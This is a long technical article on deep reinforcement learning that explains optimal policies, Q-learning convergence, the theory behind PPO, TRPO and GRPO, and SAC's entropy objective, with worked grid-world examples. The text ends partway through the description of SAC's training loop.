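# PPO, SAC and the missing guarantee that deep reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy

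## What is an optimal policy, and when is a learner guaranteed to find it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without needing to be shown the right action. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that later actions bring in more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two of the most widely used algorithms for training such networks.

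Mathematicians have proved that certain algorithms eventually find the best possible behaviour in small problems. No such proof covers PPO or SAC as people use them. The missing guarantee is easiest to understand through a small problem, and a grid with nine free squares is large enough.

### States, actions and returns

A standard example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence is a grid four squares wide and three high. A robot starts in the bottom left corner. The goal is in the top right corner, with a fire directly below it. A wall fills the second square of the middle row.

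The state is the square where the robot stands. The robot chooses an action in nine squares, which are all those except the wall, the fire and the goal. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the wall or the edge leaves the robot where it was. Entering the goal gives a reward of +1, entering the fire gives −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives 0.

Formally, this is a Markov decision process, which Ding (2026) defines in *Reinforcement Learning* by its states, its actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, the reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

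The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the shortest path to the goal, which is five moves, gets a return of 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. A robot that walks into the fire on its fourth move gets −0.729, and one that bumps against the edge forever gets 0.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Even this grid has 4⁹ = 262,144 policies that never randomise, and infinitely many that do. A policy's value function, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from state s. Its Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

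A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise. It may have several optimal policies. In the grid, for example, the robot can pass the wall on either side and still arrive in five moves. All optimal policies share the same values, V⋆ and Q⋆. A policy's suboptimality is the optimal expected return minus its own, so the robot that bumps against the edge forever has a suboptimality of 0.6561.

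An agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state, without looking further ahead. In the square to the left of the fire, Q⋆ is 0.9 for up, 0.81 for left (a wasted move into the wall), 0.729 for down and −1 for right, so the best action is up.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The optimal values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

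V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V⋆(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The unknown V⋆ appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration solves for it by starting with any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

Every value in the grid starts at 0. The first sweep gives the square beside the goal its correct value of 1. The second gives 0.9 to that square's two free neighbours, and the correct values spread outwards until the fifth sweep gives the start square 0.6561. The largest error in the table falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.6561 and then 0.

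The factor of 0.9 comes from the discount factor γ and doesn't depend on the layout. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most d in any state, and we apply one sweep to both. For a given action, the rewards are the same in both tables and cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the tables. That average is at most d, so the two values for the action differ by at most γd. Taking the best action cannot widen this gap, because the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The tables therefore differ by at most γd after the sweep. If one of them is V⋆, which a sweep leaves unchanged, then each sweep multiplies the other table's error by at most γ, and after k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times the original.

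The number of sweeps needed depends heavily on γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with two states, in which a machine is either good or worn and its owner chooses whether to keep or replace it. Bringing the error in the values below 0.01 takes 6 sweeps at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99. The policy can become optimal long before the values are accurate. At γ = 0.9, choosing the action that looks best under the current values already gives the optimal policy after the second sweep, when the values are still off by more than 3.

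A related method, policy iteration, computes the Q-function of the current policy, changes the policy to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and repeats. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes many reinforcement learning methods as versions of this loop that approximate one or both steps from data.

### Q-learning: the same result without a map

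Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. A learner usually lacks them and sees only what happens when it acts. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, it updates a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size η sets how far the entry moves towards the new target. Computing the target from another entry of the same table is called bootstrapping. The target is also a noisy, one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

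The convergence theorem, as Ding states it, covers problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. If the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, then the table converges to Q⋆ with probability 1.

The condition on visits can fail even if the learner never stops exploring. A common way to explore is ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Random actions do not help a learner that has entered a group of states with no way out. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that episodes restart only when they end, so the learner stays in such a trap forever and everything outside it gets finitely many visits. The nine squares contain no trap, but a maze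 with a pit might.

The condition on step sizes balances two dangers. If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate runs out of movement before it arrives, and if they shrink too slowly, the noise never averages out. Rawat tried four schedules on the machine problem, using a simpler relative of Q-learning that only estimates the values of a fixed policy. The true values were about 5.3 and 4.3. After 20,000 steps the results were as follows, with n counting the visits to a state:

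| Step size | Meets both conditions? | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| constant 0.05 | no | 0.17 |
| 1/n | yes | 1.71 |
| 1/n^0.7 | yes | 0.045 |
| 1/n² | no | 4.03 |

Rawat calls step-size schedules like 1/n "provably convergent and useless". Convergence is proven for 1/n, but it did ten times worse than a constant step size, which has no such proof.

Proofs of the theorem date from the early 1990s, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has since proved a version in the proof-checking language Lean, for a learner that explores with one fixed policy. A formal proof is useful because arguments of this kind easily go wrong. One of Zhang's examples is a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on an actor-critic method (a family that includes SAC). The paper later needed an erratum because a major result was false. Zhang's formal proofs do not cover learners whose exploring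 policy changes as they learn, or policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. He expects both to need major changes to the framework.

### What breaks with images, text and neural networks

The table is the first thing that has to be given up in large problems. Rawat puts the limit at a few thousand states, which is cautious, since an ordinary laptop can hold a table with millions of entries. But no computer can hold a table with an entry for every possible image. A greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has 256^7056 possible versions, a number with nearly 17,000 digits. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the number of possible thousand-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 4,700 digits. For a robot, dividing six joint angles and six joint speeds into ten levels each already gives a trillion states, and every further quantity multiplies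 that by ten. Vernade and colleagues call this growth by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality.

So practitioners replace the table with a neural network, which has far fewer parameters than there are states and can give sensible estimates for states not seen in training. The theorem then no longer applies, for several reasons. An update for one state shifts the estimates for others, whereas the proof relied on separate entries; in bad cases the errors grow with each update instead of shrinking. Even a long training run visits only a tiny fraction of the states, so it cannot visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Step sizes rarely follow the required schedule, since engineers tend to hold them constant or lower them over a fixed period. Training also ends after finitely many updates, while the theorem concerns only the limit of an endless run.

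The environment may also change during training, for instance when other learners share it. Q-learning is then generally not guaranteed to converge, although *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves convergence for one special kind of change, again with a table and endless visits to every combination. The mismatch is more basic for PPO, which makes small changes to the policy's parameters in a direction that seems to raise the expected return, rather than solving the Bellman optimality equation.

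### A ladder of guarantees

"No guarantee" can mean several things, so it helps to rank what a theorem might establish about an algorithm from strongest to weakest.

1. A global optimum in reasonable time. The algorithm gets as close as anyone likes to an optimal policy, and the work grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Value iteration with a known map and a fixed γ is here.
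2. A global optimum eventually. The algorithm gets there in the limit, with no useful bound on when. The Q-learning theorem above is of this kind, though with stronger assumptions researchers have also proved rates for the tabular case.
3. A stationary point. The parameters settle where the gradient of the expected return is zero, which may or may not be the best place.
4. Improvement at each step. No update makes the policy worse.
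5. Nothing. Training may improve the policy, go round in circles or blow up.

A policy at a stationary point can be far from optimal. In the grid, a policy that always pushes left never gets away from the edge by the starting square, so it earns 0. If it instead chooses another action with a tiny probability δ in each square, reaching the fire takes four such deviations and reaching the goal takes five, so the expected return changes only in proportion to δ⁴. The slope is therefore zero at δ = 0, and an algorithm that follows the slope never changes the policy, even though reaching the goal in five moves would return 0.6561. Steady improvement doesn't guarantee an optimal policy either. A policy whose return climbs from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175, with each gain half the last, improves forever but never reaches 0.2.

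The order of these two is partly a convention, since an algorithm can approach a stationary point through updates that sometimes hurt.

Training can succeed without a guarantee. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2024) lists world-class policies for Go, chess, shogi, StarCraft and Stratego, and better-than-human play in all the games of the standard Atari collection. Neural networks learned these without any theorem of the first two kinds. A world-class policy need not be optimal, though, and because nobody knows what perfect play in Go looks like, nobody can say how far short of it the best programs fall. Vernade and colleagues attribute the general lack of worry about missing guarantees to a difference in culture between control engineers, who work on physical machines and expect a certificate of stability or safety, and reinforcement learning researchers,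 who mostly judge a method by its benchmark scores.

### Two senses of a correct reward

A designer writes the reward, and "the reward is correct" can mean two things. A reward is correctly specified if its optimal policies in the training environment all do what the designer intends. It is rank-correct if it also ranks all the other policies as the designer would.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the same grid to show why the difference matters. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, a robot that walks into the fire and one that idles at the start fail equally, although most designers would care a good deal which they got. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of +0.5 for entering the fire instead of −1, going to the goal is still best from every square, so the reward remains correctly specified. But from the start,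 walking into the fire now yields a return of 0.36, compared with 0 for idling. The mistake is harmless if the learner finds the optimum, but it could lead a learner that falls short to prefer the fire to idling.

Even the weaker property is rare by chance. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which about 5,000 of some ten million randomly drawn reward functions, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function, so a designer can in principle always do better than chance. The designer can construct such a function by penalising every action the policy would not take, but this requires knowing the right action in every state beforehand, which leaves little to learn.

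Some goals cannot be captured by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too.

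Rank-correctness gives the designer much less freedom in choosing a reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier result by Skalse and Abate that two rewards rank all policies identically only if one can be turned into the other using three operations. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. The third, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Over an episode these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only a starting-state term that is the same for every policy.

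Two rewards that rank every policy in the same order can still produce different behaviour when a real algorithm trains on them, because the learned policy depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes in a remark that multiplying a reward by a constant sometimes makes no difference to what a network learns, whereas shaping often speeds up learning and changes which policy the network has reached after a fixed number of updates.

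## How does PPO work, and what has been proved about it?

PPO is a policy gradient method. Its policy has parameters θ (the weights, if the policy is a neural network) and chooses action a in state s with probability π_θ(a | s). A policy gradient method estimates the slope of the expected return, J(θ), with respect to each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to increase J.

### The policy gradient

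The expected return depends on an environment whose transition probabilities the learner does not know, so it is not obvious how to find the slope. A short calculation gets round this. Let p_θ(τ) be the probability of an episode τ and R(τ) its return, so that J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ). The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p equals p ∇log p, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

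The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms vanish from the derivative because they don't contain θ, which leaves the sum of ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over the steps. The learner can therefore estimate the policy gradient by playing episodes, then update the policy to make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

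This estimate is very noisy, and two changes reduce the noise without altering the average. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so only the later ones need to count, and their expected value is γᵗQ(s_t, a_t). It is also safe to subtract from Q any number that depends on the state alone. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and a common multiple of them contributes nothing on average. The usual choice is V(s). The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. The policy gradient is then

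∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ A(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions worth 101 and 99, takes each half the time, and has one parameter, the log-odds of the first action. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying by the raw return gives a gradient estimate of either 50.5 or −49.5, and it takes many samples to see that the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the advantage, which is +1 for the first action and −1 for the second, gives exactly 0.5 for every sample.

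The learner doesn't know V either, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. The critic yields a one-step estimate of the advantage, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). This estimate bootstraps, so an error in the critic biases it. The alternative is to add up all the rewards that actually followed and subtract V(s_t), which removes the bias and brings back much of the noise. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two:

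Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

This is the one-step estimate when λ = 0. When λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the full sum of rewards. A common setting is 0.95.

### The TRPO bound and why nobody uses it exactly

The gradient gives a direction but no step length. Too long a step can ruin the policy, and the ruined policy then collects the next batch of data. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, came out of an attempt to say how long a step is safe. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

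J(new) = J(old) + E_new[ Σ_t γᵗ A_old(s_t, a_t) ]

A new policy is better than the old one if its total advantage over its own episodes, measured with the old policy's values, is positive on average. But the learner only has data from the old policy's episodes. TRPO therefore uses a surrogate, L(new), which combines the new policy's action probabilities with the states that the old policy visited. At the old policy, L has the same value and slope as the expected return J. The two diverge as the new policy moves away from the old one and reaches different states.

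The theorem limits the separation:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · maxₛ KL(old ‖ new), with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

Here A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and infinite when the new one gives zero probability to an outcome the old one allowed. At the old policy the right-hand side equals J(old), so any new policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the true return. If the advantages are exact, an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse, but this alone does not guarantee that it reaches an optimal policy.

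The constant C makes the bound impractical. At γ = 0.99, it is 39,600 times A_max. If α is the largest fraction of the probability that the new policy shifts in any state, L can rise by at most 2αA_max/(1 − γ), while the penalty is at least Cα². The penalty outweighs any possible gain once α passes (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.005. So the theorem cannot guarantee that an update improves the policy if it moves more than about half a percent of the probability in even one state. Schulman and colleagues drop the penalty because it would make the steps very small. The maximum over all states is a second obstacle, because nobody can check every state when the states are images or text.

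TRPO instead maximises L subject to a limit δ on the average KL divergence over the states in the batch. This average can be tiny even if the policy changes completely in a rare state, so the original proof no longer applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that the averaged limit still caps how much worse one update can make the policy, with a cap that depends on δ. This does not guarantee improvement, although TRPO's updates usually improve the policy in experiments.

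### PPO's loop

Solving TRPO's constrained problem requires second-order information about the policy, which is slow and awkward to compute for large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which aims for similar reliability using ordinary gradient steps. PPO repeats the following loop.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the current policy, with parameters θ_old.
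2. Run the copy in several environments in parallel for a fixed number of steps, recording each state, action, reward and action probability.
3. Compute an advantage estimate for every recorded step with GAE and the critic.
4. Shuffle the steps into small batches and take a gradient step on each, raising the clipped objective below and training the critic at the same time. Go through the same data several times.
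5. Throw the data away and start again.

A typical robotics run of that period collected 2,048 steps per loop and went through them ten times. PPO needs less data because of the fourth step, since the plain policy gradient is valid for only one update per batch. Many updates on the plain objective often change the policy so much that it loses what it had learned.

The clipped objective is meant to prevent this. Let r be the ratio π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s), which starts at 1 for every recorded action. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

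min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where the clip function moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and four cases show the effect:

| Advantage | Ratio | r Â | Clipped r Â | Term used | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | makes the action likelier |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | makes the action less likely |
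| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

In the first row, a good action has already become 50% more likely. The term stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so this sample has no gradient and no longer makes the action more likely. In the third row, a bad action has become more likely, and the sample still has a gradient that corrects this because the objective takes the minimum. Clipping alone would give −2.4 there, with no gradient, so the sample would not correct the mistake.

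Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mostly because of one task. They also compared PPO with two older methods on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 30 games. Over the last 100 episodes, which reflect final performance, PPO led in only 19 games, while ACER, one of the older methods, led in 28.

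### Why clipping doesn't bound how far the policy moves

The interval from 0.8 to 1.2 only determines which samples contribute to the gradient, and does not limit how far the policy can move. At the first update after a fresh batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and nothing is clipped, so one oversized step can move the policy far outside the interval.

Later updates have a different problem, because all the samples share one set of parameters. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but the gradients from other samples can still move its ratio further from 1. Optimisers with momentum also keep moving the parameters in earlier directions for a while. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) gave the exact condition under which a small step moves a clipped ratio further from 1, and found that it held for 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. On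 almost all their tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although clipping was supposed to limit them to 1.2.

Even if every recorded ratio stayed inside the interval, the policy could still change without limit, because each ratio covers only the action that the old policy took. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of exactly 1 on that sample, but it has eliminated the third action, so the KL divergence is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove this result more generally, for three or more discrete actions and for the bell-curve policies common in robotics. TRPO's bound therefore guarantees nothing about a PPO update, clipped or not. Wang and colleagues also propose a variant that triggers clipping based on the KL divergence itself and pushes the policy back when it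 has gone too far. This variant did better than standard PPO on their benchmarks.

Much of the difficulty in analyzing PPO arises because changing the policy also changes the states it will see. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) applies the same clipped formula to a planner that chooses a whole sequence of controls from one fixed starting state. There the surrogate measures improvement exactly, and an update that does not lower the clipped objective cannot make the planner worse, provided the averages are exact. This argument is not available in reinforcement learning.

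### GRPO, the version without a critic

For language models, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the critic is often another network of similar size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage, and the clipped ratio works as in PPO. The original form of GRPO also penalises drift from a fixed reference model. Some later training runs reset that model periodically.

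If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, an ordinary policy gradient is the gradient of p. With the division, in a large group, it becomes the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), which gives extra weight to prompts where p is close to 0 or 1. The two objectives have the same best policy for a single prompt, but their best policies can differ when many prompts compete for the same parameters.

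New algorithms in this family still start from the TRPO bound and then depart from it. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives its objective from the worst-case version of the bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound with a maximum over prompts, then replaces the maximum with a batch average to make the problem tractable, as TRPO did.

### Proofs that reach a global optimum

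*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave the first convergence rate for PPO with neural networks. It proves convergence to a globally optimal policy, but for a variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. If the Q-function is known, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the current probability of each action by exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities in each state are then rescaled to add up to 1, and the policy network learns to imitate the result by regression.

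The proof tracks the KL divergence between an optimal policy and the current one. Each ideal update reduces this divergence by an amount proportional to the current suboptimality, minus a small error term that depends on the step size. The divergence starts at no more than the logarithm of the number of actions and cannot fall below zero, so the suboptimality cannot stay large for long. After K iterations, the best policy so far has a suboptimality of order 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

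This argument goes through for neural networks only under conditions that no one meets in practice:

- The networks have two layers, of which only the first learns, and its weights must stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values.
- The width of the policy network has to grow at least as K⁶. For 100 iterations that is 10¹² units before any constants, whereas the robotics policies of the time had two layers of 64.
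- A network of this kind must be able to represent the Q-function of every policy.
- The number of actions is finite, which excludes the motor torques of most robots.

The theorem also has a hidden assumption about exploration. Its bound multiplies the errors of the two networks by factors that compare the optimal policy's behaviour with the current policy's. These factors are small when the current policy has good coverage, meaning that it readily produces optimal behaviour, but they can be enormous when it doesn't, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they stay small.

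*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) analyses PPO with clipping. It builds on an earlier observation that maximising the clipped objective amounts to minimising a hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers, with the sign of the advantage as the label and its size as the weight. The first theorem shows that a policy stored in a table converges to an optimal policy in the limit. It assumes that the true advantage of every sampled action is known and that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, a condition Q-learning also requires. The second theorem covers two-layer neural networks and gives a convergence rate of 1/√T over T iterations for the best policy found so far. The clipping range ε affects only the constant in this rate. The algorithm in this theorem first improves the policy directly in each state, using the clipped objective,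 and then fits the network to the result by regression. Standard PPO applies the gradient straight to the network's weights, so the proof does not cover it.

Yin Liu and colleagues published another global convergence result in 2025. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that this result relies on a specific policy setting in which action probabilities stay away from zero. Global convergence proofs also exist for the plain policy gradient with a table and exact gradients, but the time to reach the optimal policy can be exponential in the number of states.

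### Proofs that reach a stationary point

Two analyses from 2026 study something much closer to the algorithm that people run, but they reach a weaker conclusion. Both show only that the algorithm ends near a stationary point, which could be as bad as the policy in the grid that pushes left forever and earns nothing.

The February paper, by Döring and colleagues, ignores TRPO and treats PPO as ordinary gradient ascent with some extra, slightly wrong steps. The first update on a new batch follows the true policy gradient, apart from sampling error. Later updates reuse old data and drift away from it, and the paper proves that the error in their direction is at most a constant R times the distance from θ_old. Suppose first that all averages are exact, and let η be the learning rate, G a bound on the size of the updates and Δ₀ the initial gap to the best return available. After C batches with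 K updates each, the smallest squared gradient met so far is at most

2Δ₀ / (ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G² / 6

More updates per batch shrink the first term and enlarge the second, which comes from using stale data. When the learning rate is well below its ideal value, the gain outweighs the harm, and this may be part of why PPO works. Engineers can choose a low learning rate and make up for it by reusing data they already have.

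The main theorem adds random sampling, and its bound includes two terms that remain however long training runs. One is sampling noise, which a larger batch reduces. The other comes from the critic and equals 12T²Π²b², where T is the length of an episode, Π bounds the size of ∇log π, and b is the bias of the advantage estimates. The squared gradient can never exceed T²Π²A_max², where A_max is the largest possible advantage. So once b reaches about 29% of A_max, the theorem no longer rules out any value the gradient could take.

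Several of the paper's assumptions fail in real training. It assumes a well-behaved critic, which it calls undesirable but unavoidable given the current state of deep learning theory. It also assumes that states and actions are finite, and that the gradient of log π is bounded and changes smoothly for all possible weights, which deep networks do not guarantee. Its clipping is symmetric, so a sample is ignored whenever its ratio leaves the interval, and the correction in the third row of the table above would disappear. The paper describes its constants as huge, and they are meant to explain the structure of the algorithm, not to predict a training run. It leaves GRPO to future work.

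*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses errors in the critic. These errors distort the policy's updates, and each change in the policy changes the values that the critic is trained to predict. The paper's theorem jointly bounds the squared gradient and the critic's distance from its moving target, each averaged over training. The analysis includes PPO's asymmetric clipping and its reuse of data. If the policy doesn't learn too fast relative to the critic, the two errors can't keep amplifying each other. With suitable schedules for the learning rates and batch size, both averages fall as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates. Halving the error bound then takes about eleven times as many episodes.

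The theorem depends on many conditions. The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, and its training problem must be locally convex. Every policy must give each relevant action at least a fixed probability. The KL divergence from the old policy must stay within a limit at every update, which clipping does not ensure. PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages in each batch, which the theorem excludes. The basic version also needs a batch that is large compared with the number of possible complete episodes. For thousand-token texts, that number has thousands of digits. A second version does not depend on this number, but it applies only to a critic stored as a table. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO, and their experiments use problems of two and eight steps.

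For a fixed KL budget, narrowing the clipping range ε increases the error term from clipping, which scales as (1 + 1/ε)², even though a narrower range looks more cautious. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the term from 36 to 121 times the same constant, because clipping then discards more of the true gradient. This is an upper bound, and the real error may not follow it, but 0.2 also did better than 0.1 in the 2017 robotics comparison.

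### What experiments found inside PPO

The proofs assume accurate gradient estimates, a good critic and a surrogate objective that tracks the true return. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) checked all three on simulated walking and hopping robots.

The researchers approximated the true gradient from ten million steps of experience and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 steps, the usual number at the time. The estimates were poorly aligned with the true gradient. The alignment got worse on harder tasks and later in training, and was sometimes zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, but their rewards stayed far below the maximum possible.

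The critic fitted its training targets well, but those targets were built from its own earlier predictions. Compared with the actual returns, its values were off by about 50% on the walking task. The critic reduced the noise in the gradient only a little, and much less than the true value function would have. Yet agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why such a small reduction in noise matters so much.

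The surrogate matched the true return early in training, but by the 300th iteration on the humanoid task, PPO's updates raised the surrogate and lowered the true return. More data mostly fixed this in TRPO. In PPO the problem persisted even with a million steps of data per update, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments used small networks and small batches, and some of PPO's fragility reportedly disappears with larger ones, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to training large language models.

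*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO came from small additions to the code, such as rescaling rewards or lowering the learning rate during training. Papers mention these additions in passing or not at all, but they also changed how the algorithms behaved in basic ways. In the 2018 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, PPO ran with reward normalisation and TRPO without it, so a reader comparing their scores could easily have credited the difference to clipping.

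Researchers are still finding such details. Döring and colleagues noticed one in GAE, which is supposed to average advantage estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with steadily falling weights. When an episode ends, the usual code gives all the leftover weight to the longest estimate available, which is also the noisiest. Ten steps before the end, with λ = 0.95, that estimate gets 63% of the weight, compared with 8% in a properly rescaled average. Over 20 runs with otherwise default settings, correcting the weights made PPO learn substantially faster on Lunar Lander, a game in which the last moments before touchdown decide the result.

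Most implementations also omit the factor γᵗ from the policy gradient. Without it, the updates do not follow the gradient of the discounted return, the quantity most of these theorems are about. Döring and colleagues keep the factor in their proof but regard omitting it as harmless in practice.

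## How does SAC work, and can the policy it aims for be the wrong one?

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps old data and trains on it many times, whereas PPO discards its data after every loop. Reusing data suits physical robots, because every step takes time and wears the hardware. SAC also maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, rather than the reward alone, so a run that works perfectly can still end at a policy that does not maximise the expected return.

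### Reward plus entropy

Entropy measures how random a policy's choice of action is. With finitely many actions it is H = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s). This is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that chooses evenly among four. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced an algorithm that maximises

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r_t + α H(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

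The temperature α is the weight on entropy relative to reward. The entropy bonus covers future steps as well as the current one, so an action can look good merely because it leads to states where acting randomly loses little reward.

Values that include the bonus are called soft values:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ], V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α ln π(a | s) ]

For given Q-values, the policy with the highest soft value takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Its soft value is V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α). If there are two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0, this policy takes the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.995% of the time at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the soft value approaches the largest Q-value.

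For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral. Choosing evenly from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is below 1 and falls without limit as w shrinks towards zero. A policy that always applies the same torque has an entropy of minus infinity, so it cannot be the best policy under SAC's objective, however small α is.

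### SAC's loop

The version of SAC in common use comes from a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). This version repeats the following loop.

1. Take an action with the current policy and store the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million steps.
2. Draw 256 stored steps at random.
3. Train two critics to predict the soft Q-function. The target for both is r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α ln π(a′ | s′) ], where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy.
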